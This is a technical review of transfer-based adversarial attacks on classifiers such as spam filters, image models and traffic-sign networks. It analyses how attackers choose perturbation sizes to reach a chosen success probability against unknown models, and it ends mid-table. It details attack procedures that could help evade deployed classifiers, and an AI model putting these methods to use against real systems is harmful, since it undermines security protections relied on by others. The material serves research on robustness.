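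The shortest path to the surrogate's boundary may thus rely on coefficients that the attacker knows poorly. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, give a more extreme example, in which moving perpendicular to one linear classifier's boundary never changes another classifier's predictions. They also prove that if two linear classifiers are trained on independent samples of size $n$, then under mild conditions, with probability at least $1-4/n^2$, moving along some single direction makes both misclassify a large part of their training data. But the proof constructs this direction from examples in both training sets, and Gubri's attacker has only one. The theorem also doesn't limit how far the attacker has to move along this direction.

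### The surrogate is a random draw too

A more basic problem is that the formula treats the surrogate's coefficients as the centre of the distribution from which the defender's coefficients come. The surrogate is also trained on a random training set, so its coefficients have errors too. When two models are trained on independent data, the variance of the difference between their coefficients is the sum of the coefficients' variances, but Gubri's formula includes only one.

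Suppose the attacker has $n_a$ training examples and the defender $n_d$. The variance of a coefficient is roughly proportional to one over the number of examples, so the difference between the two models has a variance of about $(1+n_a/n_d)V$, where $V$ is the attacker's estimate. Averaged over pairs of surrogate and defender, the success probability is then about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{\sqrt{1+n_a/n_d}}\right).$$

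| Chosen α | Attacker has a quarter of the defender's data | Same amount | Four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 87% | 82% | 72% |
| 0.95 | 93% | 88% | 77% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 95% | 85% |

With equal amounts of data, an attacker who chooses a 99% success probability succeeds about 95% of the time, failing five times as often as intended. If the attacker has more data, the success rate falls further, because the formula assumes that the defender's model is as precise as the surrogate. Gubri assumes that both sides have very large training sets, which justifies the normal approximation but doesn't remove the error, because the error depends only on the ratio of the two sizes.

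An attacker who knows roughly how much data the defender has can correct for this by multiplying $V$ by $1+n_a/n_d$. In the first example with one feature, if both sides have the same amount of data, the intensity for α = 0.9 rises from 1.42 to 2.07. The ceiling falls from 97.7% to 92%, so α = 0.95 is no longer possible.

If the two training sets overlap, the models share some errors, which cancel in the difference. When the sets are the same size and share half their examples, the variance of the difference is about $V$, so the uncorrected formula happens to be right. This adjustment assumes few features relative to the number of examples. With more features, *Central limit theorems for high-dimensional ridge regression under uniform subsampling* (2026) cites work by Bellec and Koriyama on how fits to overlapping samples depend on each other.

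### Spambase

Gubri tried the method on two public datasets, one of which was Spambase, a collection of emails labelled as spam or legitimate. Gubri fitted logistic regression to it in three ways: with iteratively reweighted least squares (IRLS), the usual algorithm in statistics software; with liblinear, a solver common in machine learning, without regularisation; and with liblinear and an L2 penalty. The three models were almost equally accurate, at 92.6% to 92.8% on new emails, but they gave very different intensities for the same spam email at α = 0.95.

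| Fitting method | λ | Surrogate's score before | Surrogate's score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRLS | 12.06 | 15.8 | −174 |
| liblinear, unregularised | 1.33 | 13.7 | −4.6 |
| liblinear, L2 penalty | 1.28 | 14.0 | −3.9 |

(The scores follow from the spam probabilities that Gubri reports.)

Gubri traces the difference mainly to one coefficient, the 41st. IRLS estimated it at −48.08, and unregularised liblinear at −3.07. Its variance was 1,333 larger under IRLS, while no other entry of the two covariance matrices differed by more than 12.56. The standard deviation under IRLS was therefore at least 36.5, so the coefficient was at most 1.3 standard deviations from zero. Under the formula's assumptions, at least 9% of defenders would get a positive coefficient. Since $\delta_0$ is proportional to the coefficients, a single large and imprecisely estimated coefficient can dominate both the direction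 of the attack and the uncertainty about it.

Gubri concludes that the attacker needs to know how the defender fits the model. That is reasonable, but the result also raises doubts about the variances. IRLS and unregularised liblinear should reach the same maximum of the likelihood, so estimates as far apart as −48 and −3 suggest that at least one algorithm stopped before reaching it or still applied a slight penalty. The covariance formula describes how the maximum varies between training sets, so it may not describe a fit that stopped early.

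For the same email, Gubri also computed λ for α from 0 to 1. Above α = 0.5, IRLS required the highest intensity, and its curve was the first to rise steeply as α approached 1. A ceiling on the success probability would produce a curve of this shape.

Gubri's main practical conclusion is that an attacker shouldn't multiply every perturbation by the same number. A single multiplier would be too small for some inputs and larger than necessary for others, because the formula requires a margin of $z_\alpha\sqrt{v}$ in the score. If the standard deviation of the defender's score is 0.5, the margin for α = 0.9 is 0.64. An input with a surrogate score of 2 then needs λ = 1.32, but one with a score of 8 needs only 1.08, because its $\delta_0$ is already four times as long.

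### Does regularisation help the attacker?

Gubri also varied the strength of the L2 penalty on Spambase. With a very weak penalty, the intensities were unstable, which Gubri counts as good for the defender. A strong penalty made the coefficients much less variable, which reduced the intensities. When the penalty was strong enough to lower accuracy, the intensities rose again and then fell to zero, because the unaltered emails were already misclassified often enough. Gubri suggests that defenders may face a trade-off between performance and security.

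The example with two features shows how a penalty could help the attacker. Both coefficients are 1, with variances of 0.04 and 1. To a first approximation, a penalty of strength $r = 2$ shrinks the first coefficient to 0.86 and the second to 0.2. The shortest route to the boundary then mostly changes the first feature, whose effect the attacker can rely on, and the ceiling on the success probability along this route rises from 97.5% to more than 99.999%.

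But λ is only a multiple of $\delta_0$, and the penalty also changes the length of $\delta_0$. A lower λ doesn't mean a smaller perturbation if the boundary is now further away, and there are reasons to expect that it often is. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* proposes that a linear classifier's boundary tilts towards the data when the classifier overfits noisy examples, and that L2 regularisation should therefore make it less vulnerable. Demontis and colleagues compared weakly and strongly regularised versions of several classifiers, including logistic regression, on handwritten digits. Strongly regularised targets were less vulnerable to direct attacks of a given size, and attacks built on strongly regularised surrogates transferred better on average, even when the surrogates were trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data.

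A penalty may therefore increase the distance to the boundary and reduce the extra distance the attacker needs beyond it, as a fraction of the distance to the boundary. Which effect is larger depends on the total size $|\lambda|\,\|\delta_0\|$. Gubri reports only λ, so the results don't establish the suggested trade-off.

### Cats and dogs

The other dataset contained 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. Gubri reduced them to 64 by 64 pixels, which still left 12,288 features. That was too many for IRLS, so Gubri used a different solver with an L2 penalty and chose the penalty's strength from 100 candidates by cross-validation. The number of features is also a problem for the attack, because $V$ has about 151 million entries and computing it requires inverting a matrix of the same size.

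The classifier got 73% of its training images right but only 58% of new ones. Gubri computed intensities for α = 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95. They varied widely between images, and more widely as α rose. The initial perturbations differed in length, and the coefficients were more uncertain in some directions than in others.

Two images illustrate the method. The surrogate correctly classified one as a cat, and the attack's intensity rose with α as usual. It misclassified the other, and the formula gave an 88% chance that a defender's model would do the same. The attacker could therefore leave this image unchanged for α = 0.75, but needed negative intensities for 0.9 and 0.95. Gubri reports that a person couldn't distinguish any of the altered images from the originals. However, a defender's model as inaccurate as the surrogate would misclassify 42% of new images without any attack.

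### The missing test

For both datasets, Gubri reports the intensities that the formula produces, but not how often the altered inputs fool separately trained models. The experiments therefore show that one can compute λ and that it varies between inputs, but not that an attacker who chooses 90% succeeds 90% of the time.

The missing test would be easy to run on Spambase. A researcher could split the emails into two parts, train the surrogate on one, and train many defender models on random samples from the other. They would then measure the share of defenders that each altered email fools and compare the average share with α. Repeating this with different surrogates would show whether the missing variance lowers success as much as the calculation above predicts.

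No later study seems to have done this. Gubri (2023), in *What Matters in Model Training to Transfer Adversarial Examples*, still treats the target's unknown parameters as random, but for neural networks. The experiments that measure transfer between separately trained logistic regressions don't let the attacker choose a success probability. The attacks in *Transferability in Machine Learning* aimed to fool the surrogate with nearly every example, and Demontis and colleagues fixed the perturbation budget. Attacks on logistic regression often transferred in both studies, but the results can't show whether α is calibrated.

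### When there are many features

The covariance formula is a large-sample result for a fixed number of features. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, show that it can fail badly when the number of features is a substantial fraction of the number of examples. In their simulation of unregularised logistic regression with 4,000 examples and 800 independent features, the fitted coefficients were on average about 1.5 times too large. The coefficients for features with no real effect had a standard deviation of 4.75, while the classical formula predicts 2.66. Ordinary software reported standard errors below 4.5.

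The inflated coefficients aren't a problem for the attacker, because the defender's coefficients are inflated by the same factor and only the sign of the score determines the prediction. The extra variance is a problem, however, and one can use the theory of Sur and Candès to calculate how serious it would be for Gubri's attack.

In their setting, a fitted coefficient behaves like 1.499 times the true one plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 4.744. The true scores have a variance of 5, so the signal contributes $1.499^2\times5=11.2$ to the variance of a fitted model's scores, and the noise contributes $0.2\times4.744^2=4.5$. Two models trained on separate samples share the signal but not the noise, so the cosine of the angle between their coefficient vectors is about 11.2/15.7, or 0.71. A perturbation along the surrogate's coefficients then changes the defender's score only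 71% as much as a direct attack of the same size.

Suppose the attacker chooses α = 0.95. If they use the classical standard deviation of 2.66 for every coefficient, the altered input ends up on the intended side of the defender's boundary only about 69% of the time, averaged over inputs. With 4.5, the upper limit of what the software reported, this rises to only about 80%. For an input with a surrogate score of 4, the formula gives an intensity of 1.5 to 1.8, but actually succeeding 95% of the time would require 2.6.

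This matters less for Spambase, which has 57 features and 4,601 emails, so $p/n$ is only slightly above 1%. Rare words and imperfect fits are probably a bigger concern there than the number of features. The photographs are a much harder case, because the number of features is about half the number of images.

At that ratio, the unregularised estimate may not exist. If a flat boundary classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its coefficients always makes the training labels more probable, so no finite coefficients maximise the likelihood. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) works out when this happens for normally distributed features. If the labels are unrelated to the features and the two classes are equally common, a separating boundary almost always exists once $p/n$ exceeds 1/2. The threshold is lower if the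 features help predict the labels. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate in high-dimensional binary response generalized linear models* (2019) extends the result to elliptical feature distributions, a wider family.

With 12,288 features, a ratio of 1/2 corresponds to 24,576 training images. Gubri's dataset had 25,000 images, so the ratio exceeds 1/2 if more than 424 were kept for testing. Gubri attributes the low accuracy to the data not being linearly separable. Pixels aren't normally distributed, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but it suggests that a flat boundary could have separated the training images perfectly. The L2 penalty would then explain why the classifier got only 73% of them right and why its coefficients were finite.

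An attacker in this position can't use the theory of Sur and Candès to correct the classical formulas, because those corrections don't apply where the maximum likelihood estimate doesn't exist (*Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*, 2023). *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi, 2019) gives a corresponding theory for penalised fits, which also assumes independent, normally distributed features. Each fitted coefficient is approximately the true one times a factor $m$, plus normal noise with standard deviation τ. Solving three equations gives $m$ and τ. In simulations with 250 features, the theory closely matched the average results of 100 trials.

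If the surrogate and the defender's model train on separate samples of the same size with the same penalty, the cosine between their coefficient vectors follows directly:

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{m^2b^2}{m^2b^2+\tau^2},$$

where $b$ is the root-mean-square size of the true coefficients. Salehi and colleagues find that a stronger penalty lowers both $m$ and τ. It therefore improves the alignment of the two models only as long as τ falls proportionally faster than $m$. An attacker could use $m$ and τ in place of the classical covariance matrix to work out the intensity for a chosen α. They would first have to estimate $b$, which Sur and Candès show how to do for unpenalised models by finding the ratio of features to examples at which the estimate stops existing.

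## Neural networks with unknown parameters

The formula for logistic regression requires knowing how the coefficients vary from one training set to the next. Gubri suggested extending the method to other models whose parameters have a known distribution, but nobody has a usable distribution for neural networks. Each layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. Training starts from random weights and can end at many different sets of weights that fit the data about equally well, so the weights don't scatter around a single centre as the coefficients of a logistic regression do.

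The rest of the derivation fails as well. A network's score isn't a weighted sum of its parameters, so it need not follow a normal distribution even if the parameters do. The decision boundary is also curved, so doubling a perturbation that just reaches the surrogate's boundary may leave the input barely past it, or move it into another region where the label is right again. Finally, the covariance matrix would be too large to use. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with about 25 million parameters, it would have more than 600 trillion entries.

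### Counting the networks that a perturbation fools

An attacker can still estimate the success probability by counting. Suppose they train $N$ networks $F_1,\dots,F_N$ that the defender might plausibly have trained. The estimate for a perturbation δ is the share of them that it fools:

$$\hat p(\delta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\big(F_k(x+\delta)\ne y\big).$$

The attacker then wants the smallest δ for which this share is at least α. The share changes in jumps and is flat in between, so its gradient doesn't show which way to change δ. The attacker therefore has to optimise a smooth loss and use the share to decide when the perturbation is large enough. The steps below are one way to do this, and most of them use existing methods.

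1. List the architectures, training sets and training settings that the defender might use, with a probability for each.
2. Draw combinations at random from this list and train a network for each. Divide the networks at random into three groups, for crafting, selection and testing.
3. Choose a series of increasing budgets. For each one, run a fixed-budget attack on the crafting networks.
4. Count the share of selection networks that each perturbation fools, and keep the smallest perturbation that fools at least a share α. If none does, try larger budgets or accept a lower α.
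5. Count the share of test networks that the chosen perturbation fools. This is the estimate of its success probability.

Training the networks takes the most computation. The attack itself can take little, because Gubri and colleagues compute each gradient step on a single network and switch to another for the next step, so 50 steps take the same amount of computation however many networks there are.

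Liu and Zhang (2022) come close to steps 3 and 4 in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*. They object to the large fixed budgets of earlier transfer attacks and use a separate validation model to choose the best budget for each image. They also split the available models into two groups, each diverse and different from the other. Adding a chosen α would only require counting how many validation models an image fools. However, the smallest budget that transfers may still allow visible changes. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial images on people, included an attack of this kind and could not establish that the attack's images were indistinguishable from real ones.

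### Why the count needs fresh networks

If an attacker chooses a perturbation and estimates its success on the same models, the estimate will be too high on average. In the example of the spam filter with an unknown threshold, suppose the attacker draws ten possible thresholds at random and lowers the email's score just enough to pass nine of the ten filters. The reduction appears to have a 90% chance of success, but on average it passes only 9/11 of all possible filters, or 82%, because the attacker has stopped exactly at one of the drawn thresholds. With 100 thresholds, a reduction that just passes 90 of them has an average success probability of 89%.

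The attacker in this example adjusts only one number. An image has thousands of adjustable values, so it is much easier to overfit the perturbation to the networks used for crafting. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) notes that perturbations with similar losses on the crafting networks can have very different losses on other networks from the same distribution. It derives an upper bound on the expected loss over that distribution. One part of the bound depends on the number of crafting networks, and the other is the worst loss on those networks when the altered input moves slightly. An attacker therefore has reason to prefer a perturbation that still works after small changes.

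Selection introduces a smaller bias of the same kind. With 20 selection networks and α = 0.9, a perturbation has to fool at least 18 of them. A perturbation whose true success probability is only 80% will do so 21% of the time. An attacker who tries many budgets and keeps the smallest that passes has several chances to get such a lucky result, so step 5 uses a third group.

### Where the networks come from

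The most direct method is to repeat the defender's training from different random starting weights. Gubri and colleagues note that if the attacker knows the architecture, training data and training algorithm, networks trained independently are exact draws from the distribution of the defender's parameters. But each draw requires a full training run.

Their own method is an approximation that takes less computation. It treats the defender's weights as a draw from the Bayesian posterior, which describes how plausible each set of weights is given the training data. They sample from it with cyclical stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (cSGLD), which obtains several networks from one long training run. Each cycle starts with large steps that carry the weights away from the previous solution. The steps then shrink, and the algorithm adds noise and saves the weights at intervals.

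On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, examples crafted on cSGLD samples transferred as well as those crafted on 4.4 to 6 independently trained networks, and took 2.5 to 3.5 times less training computation. Against a ResNet-50 target, an iterative ℓ∞ attack succeeded 79% of the time with cSGLD and 48% with a single ordinary network. Less computationally demanding methods that sample around only one solution did well on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, but on ImageNet they did worse than methods that visited several solutions.

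These comparisons measure how useful the sampled networks are for crafting adversarial examples. Estimating a success probability is more demanding, because the share of sampled networks that an example fools has to match the share it would fool among the networks the defender might have. Gubri and colleagues didn't test whether it does. They suspect that correlation between samples explains why adding more of them eventually stopped helping on CIFAR-10, for example after six cycles of cSGLD. If the outcomes on any two of 20 networks have a correlation of 0.3, the 20 networks give about as precise an estimate of the success probability as three independent ones. It therefore seems sensible to use posterior samples for crafting and to save independent training runs for selection and testing.

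*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) argues that surrogates are never really independent, because the same inputs tend to be easy or difficult for models trained for similar tasks. This is a problem for theories that average over inputs, but less of a problem when counting successes for one fixed image. If the networks come from separate training runs that follow the attacker's list, their outcomes are independent draws, and an image that is easy for every network has a low success probability. Dependence becomes a problem if the attacker downloads networks that share layers from the same earlier model.

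When the architecture is unknown too, Gubri and colleagues average over several architectures. In theory each one's weight depends on its prior probability and on how well it explains the training data, but in the experiments they weighted all architectures equally. They then left out one architecture at a time and attacked it with examples crafted on four others. With cSGLD and an ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10, the results were:

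| Architecture left out | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| PreResNet-164 | 96.5% |
| PreResNet-110 | 96.4% |
| Wide ResNet | 84.8% |
| VGG-16 | 49.2% |
| VGG-19 | 45.2% |

The two VGG networks belong to an older family than the other three, which are residual networks. Fewer than half of the examples fooled VGG-19, even with VGG-16 among the surrogates. An attacker who counted successes only on residual networks would greatly overestimate the success rate against a defender who uses VGG. Testing on more training runs of the same residual architectures wouldn't reveal the error.

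Studies of what makes a good surrogate predict only average success rates. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that success against a given target correlates strongly with how smooth the surrogate is and how similar it is to the target. The surrogate's robustness is a poor guide. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under direct attack, took surrogates from across the ranking, and tried nine attacks. The correlation between a surrogate's robustness and the success of its examples ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* adds that a common test protocol can overestimate how well an attack method transfers, because a favourable choice of surrogate can produce high transfer rates. The success rate an attacker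 takes from such a test may therefore reflect a lucky match between surrogate and target.

### The confidence margin κ

Raising κ, the lead that the wrong class must have in the surrogate's scores, makes transfer more likely without telling the attacker how likely. In the attack by Carlini and Wagner, the attacker picks a wrong class $t$ and minimises the size of the perturbation plus a multiple of

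$$\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z_i(x')$ is the surrogate's raw score for class $i$. This term falls as class $t$ catches up with the other classes and then overtakes them. Once class $t$ leads by κ, the term stays at −κ, so a longer lead brings no further reward and the algorithm can only improve by shrinking the perturbation. The result is approximately the smallest perturbation that gives class $t$ a lead of κ.

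The κ needed for almost certain transfer depends on both the target and the surrogate. It was 20 for the ordinary target and 40 for the distilled one. Distillation made the digit network's scores about 83 times as large on average, so a lead of 20 on the distilled network would correspond to a lead of only about 0.24 on the ordinary one.

An attacker can estimate the missing probability by counting how many of the selection networks a perturbation fools. Step 3 of the algorithm can use a series of values for κ instead of a series of budgets, and the attacker keeps the smallest perturbation that fools a share α of the networks. They have to repeat this for every image because the chance of success at a given κ can vary between images.

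### Twenty new networks for every example

Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, measured how well single adversarial examples work against many newly trained networks. They were designing a defence for products such as driver-assistance systems, where an attacker could buy one car, extract its classifier, and craft examples that work on every car of the same model. In their defence, each car trains its own new networks after it leaves the factory.

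The researchers trained a base network on each of three datasets, handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. They then crafted adversarial examples on each base network with Carlini and Wagner's attack at κ = 0, and every example fooled the network it was crafted on. Against one new network with the same architecture, the success rate was 6.7% for digits, 17.3% for CIFAR-10 and 7.2% for traffic signs.

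They then ran each example on 20 new networks. In 49% of cases all 20 gave the same answer, and in 99.5% of those cases the example fooled none of them. If every example in a dataset had the same chance of fooling each new network, only about 17% of examples would have failed on all 20, averaged over the three datasets. So the examples must differ widely in their chances of fooling a new network, even though all of them were certain to fool the base network. To find the promising examples, an attacker needs a count of the networks each example fools rather than an average success rate.

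Song and colleagues also raised κ on CIFAR-10, and the attack succeeded more often against a new network as the perturbation grew. But larger perturbations were easier to see. On the digits, the changes were almost imperceptible at κ = 0 and clearly visible at κ = 45, and at κ = 95 they sometimes erased the digit.

The defence saves time by adding random noise to the base network's weights and retraining, rather than training each network from scratch. At the lowest noise level, this takes between a quarter and a half as many passes through the training data. Producing twenty traffic-sign networks took about 45 minutes on a small onboard computer. Song and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the base network, the training data and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise drawn for a particular car. An attacker with this knowledge could run the same procedure to draw networks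 from the defender's exact distribution, using about as much computation as the defender does.

The car also takes a majority vote among its networks, so the attacker has to change the result of the vote. Suppose there are two classes and 20 networks, and an example fools each network independently with the same probability. The example's chance of fooling at least 11 networks is 0.4% if that probability is 25%, and 98.6% if it is 75%. Voting therefore protects the defender against examples that barely cross the base network's boundary but helps an attacker who has added enough margin. In tests at κ = 0, Song and colleagues found that the networks that misclassified an example tended to choose different wrong labels, which helps the defender further. The car can also treat such disagreement as a sign of an attack, so an attacker who wants to avoid detection needs most of the networks to make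 the same mistake.

### Can an attacker predict whether one example will transfer?

In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Ziv Katzir and Yuval Elovici argue that transfer is much less of a threat than one might infer from success rates. An example transfers only if one of the target's decision boundaries separates it from the original input. Those boundaries depend on the training data, the algorithm and, where data are sparse, the random initial weights. An attacker who can copy everything else still can't copy those weights, and so can't know whether a particular example will work. Katzir and Elovici think that this rules out transfer attacks for anyone who can't risk failing. Their example is a person who alters their appearance to get past an airport's face recognition system, for whom even an 80% chance of success is unacceptable.

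Their experiments support the claim that an attacker cannot be certain of success. They used one network to craft 100 adversarial examples for each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits, then tested them on 100 other networks that differed only in their initial weights. On average, an example fooled 8% of the target networks, and very few images had an average of 80% or more. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, the average was 36%. However, the attack was designed to place its examples very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, so these low rates apply to examples with almost no margin. An attacker who chooses α would add a margin.

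The share of the 100 targets that an example fools is the same kind of estimate as the one in step 5. In the digit experiment, Katzir and Elovici found that examples made from the same image had very similar shares, with a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.18 across all examples. They take this as evidence that transfer is local and hard to predict. But it also means that an attacker who has tested a few examples from one image can predict fairly well how others from that image will do.

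On CIFAR-10, the reported standard deviation across examples was 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.48 for a mean of 0.36. If this is correct, most examples fool either nearly all the targets or nearly none, so single outcomes would be fairly predictable. But perfect transfer was reportedly extremely rare, which is hard to reconcile with such a high standard deviation, so the figure may not be reliable.

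Replacing the surrogate with one trained from different random weights changed only about 20% of the outcomes, but many of the examples counted fooled no target in either version. Among the rest, the two versions had the same outcome only 27% of the time. This is a good reason not to trust a single surrogate. But the two surrogates produced different altered images, so the result doesn't rule out estimating the success probability of either image.

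The last experiment, which used random forests as targets instead of neural networks, is more damaging. The average share of models an example fooled rose from 8% to 74%, and the correlation between the share of networks and the share of forests it fooled was only 0.24. An attacker who samples only neural networks therefore learns very little about a defender who uses a forest. The forests were easier to fool here, but an attacker who is wrong about the type of model can't count on the real target being easier to fool.

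The objection rules out certainty about a single attempt, but an attacker can still choose α, the odds of success they accept. The person at the airport would need an α above 0.8, or a different plan. Very high values are hard to verify, though. An example with a 99% success probability has a 37% chance of fooling all of 100 test networks, so a perfect score on 100 networks can't establish a success probability of 99.9%. Katzir and Elovici's conclusion may hold in practice for attackers who need to be almost certain, because of the cost of training enough networks.

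*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) still cites their study as showing that reliable prediction is nearly impossible. After that study, Elovici worked on a partial solution. In *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2022), Levy, Amit and colleagues share the concern that every failed attempt risks exposing the attacker, and they use surrogates to rank examples by how likely they are to transfer. A ranking is enough to choose the best of several candidates, but an attacker who wants to reach a particular α needs the probability itself.

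### When the defender randomises

Some defenders add randomness to the classifier, so the same image can get a different label each time. They may add noise to the input, crop it at random, or switch off random parts of the network (dropout). The success probability is then a property of the defender's system, and an attacker who can query the system can measure it by submitting the same image repeatedly.

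This randomness disrupts ordinary query attacks. HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the predicted labels, repeatedly searches along the line between an adversarial image and the original for the point where the label changes. A single wrong label can send the search to the wrong part of the line. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) randomly changed 5% of a digit classifier's predicted labels, and the median perturbation from HopSkipJump rose from 0.006 to 0.022 (in ℓ2 distance, scaled for image size).

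Their own attack, PopSkipJump, estimates how the probability changes along the line. If $u$ runs from 0 at the adversarial image to 1 at the original, it assumes that the probability of the correct label is

$$p(u)=\eta+(1-2\eta)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-4s(u-z)}},$$

where $z$ is the centre of the curve, $s$ its steepness and $\eta$ the rate of errors that occur however far the image is from the boundary. The attack chooses each query to be as informative as possible about these three numbers and updates its estimates after every answer. With 5% or even 10% of the answers changed, the median perturbation stayed at 0.006.

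PopSkipJump aims for the centre of the curve, where the correct label has a probability of one half. The same curve also gives the point for any other α between η and 1 − η:

$$u_\alpha = z-\frac{1}{4s}\,\ln\frac{\alpha-\eta}{1-\alpha-\eta}.$$

With $z = 0.5$, $s = 10$ and no background errors, an attacker who wants a 90% success probability needs a perturbation 11% larger than the one that reaches the centre. With a background error rate of $\eta = 0.05$, the perturbation has to be 14% larger, and no point on the line has a success probability as high as 95%.

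Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that randomised defences offer almost no extra robustness against this kind of attack, although at high noise levels the attack may need a million queries. They measure robustness by the distance to the point where the correct and the adversarial label are equally likely, which is α = 0.5 if there are only two classes. Randomisation can make the curve less steep without moving that point. If $s$ falls from 10 to 5 in the example without background errors, the extra perturbation needed for 90% success doubles from 11% to 22%. Their result therefore does not show how much more perturbation an attacker needs against a randomised defence to succeed more than half the time.

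## Guaranteeing success under the attacker's own random noise

The attacker can also add the randomness. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes an attack that adds fresh noise to every altered input and guarantees that at least a share α of the results fool the model. The model is fixed, and the attacker can query it but sees only the predicted labels. Hong and colleagues call the attack certifiable because a statistical test backs the stated probability.

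Write $\nu$ for the noise and $x'$ for the centre, the altered input before the noise. The attacker's problem is again one with a chance constraint:

$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}_{\nu}\big(f(x'+\nu)\ne y\big)\ \ge\ \alpha.$$

The full perturbation is the shift of the centre plus the noise, $\delta = x'-x+\nu$. The formal definition of the attack includes only the constraint. A search then reduces the distance, but is not guaranteed to find the minimum.

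Gubri's attacker can't avoid uncertainty about the defender's model, but this attacker could leave out the noise and use one altered input that always works. Adding the noise makes the attacker's queries less alike and lets one search yield an unlimited supply of different adversarial examples.

### Counting errors

Nobody can compute the probability in the constraint exactly, because that would require knowing the model's label at every point the noise can reach. The attacker instead draws $N$ noisy copies of $x'$, submits them, and counts the number $k$ that the model gets wrong. The share $k/N$ estimates the probability but may be too high by luck, so the attack uses the Clopper–Pearson lower bound. This is the value of $p$ that solves

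$$\sum_{i=k}^{N}\binom{N}{i}p^i(1-p)^{N-i} = q,$$

where $q$ is the error level, such as 5% for 95% confidence. If the true probability were lower than this $p$, a count as high as $k$ would occur less than 5% of the time.

When all $N$ draws succeed, the lower bound on the success probability is $p = q^{1/N}$, where $q$ is one minus the confidence level. To certify a success probability of 95% with 95% confidence, the attacker needs 59 successes in 59 draws, because $0.05^{1/59}$ is just over 0.95. If one draw fails, they need 93 draws. Certifying a success probability of 99% with the same confidence takes at least 299 draws.

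The same bound applies to an attacker who tests a perturbation on independently trained networks. If the perturbation fools 20 out of 20, the attacker can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success probability is at least 86%. When the randomness comes from the attacker's own noise, though, another trial takes one query instead of a training run.

Hong and colleagues set the error level at 0.1%. Their main experiments used 50 draws per count, which can certify a success probability of at most 87%, even if every draw succeeds. An attacker who wanted α = 0.9 would need more draws. The tests with high values of α used 500 or 1,000 draws, which can certify up to 98.6% or 99.3%.

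The 0.1% error level applies to each count separately, but the search for a first centre may try up to 85 candidates and keep the first one that passes. The chance that an inadequate candidate passes could therefore be as high as 8.5%. An attacker can correct for this by dividing the error level by the number of planned counts. With 1,000 draws, this lowers the highest certifiable probability only from 99.3% to 98.9%.

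The count requires no assumptions about the model's architecture or training. It also works if the defender's system is random, in which case the certified probability averages over both the attacker's and the defender's randomness. However, it assumes that the system treats each query independently and stays the same afterwards. If the defender retrains the model, the attacker is again uncertain about its parameters.

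### Moving the centre without another count

The attack first needs a centre that passes the count. One way to find it is to change the image until its internal features in a pretrained surrogate network differ strongly from those of the original image. The other is to start from an image of random pixels, which the model will almost certainly misclassify, and repeatedly halve the distance to the original. Either way, the first centre is often further from the original than it needs to be.

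The attacker can then use a theorem to move the centre closer. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and the certified probability at $x'$ is $p$, the success probability remains at least α after any move of ℓ2 length up to

$$\sigma\big[\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big].$$

With σ = 0.25, $p$ = 0.99 and α = 0.9, this is 0.25 × (2.33 − 1.28), or 0.26.

The formula comes from the case of a flat decision boundary. If 99% of the noisy copies land on the wrong side, the centre must be 2.33 standard deviations beyond the boundary, a distance of 0.58. If the attacker moves the centre straight back towards the boundary by 0.26, it is still 0.32 beyond, or 1.28 standard deviations, and 90% of the copies still fool the model. By the theorem, a flat boundary at right angles to the move is the worst case, so the success probability after the move is at least as high with a boundary of any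 other shape.

The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests. Among all regions that contain 99% of the noise around the old centre, the lemma identifies the one that contains the least of the noise around the new centre. For normally distributed noise, this region is everything on one side of a flat surface. The argument comes from randomised smoothing, a defence that averages a classifier's answers over random noise and guarantees that small perturbations won't change the result. The attack uses the same argument to guarantee that the classifier's error persists.

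The theorem holds in every direction, so the attacker can choose which way to move. If none of the draws failed, the centre moves straight towards the original input. If some did, the attacker looks for a direction that still leads roughly towards the original but is at right angles to the lines from the failed draws to the centre, so that the move follows the boundary instead of crossing it. The attacker then counts again, which usually allows another move. Each move is short. When σ = 0.25 and α = 0.9, even 1,000 successes in 1,000 draws allow a move of only 0.30.

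A version of the theorem covers any continuous noise distribution. The permitted distance then usually has no simple formula, so the attacker estimates it by simulation. The simulation requires no queries because it uses only the noise distribution and the certified probability.

### What a higher α costs

Hong and colleagues varied α from 50% to 95% on CIFAR-10, using σ = 0.25 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The distances below are averages in the ℓ2 norm. The last column gives the share of images for which the attack found a noise distribution that it could certify at α.

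| α | Distance to the centre | Total distance, with noise | Counts per image | Images certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
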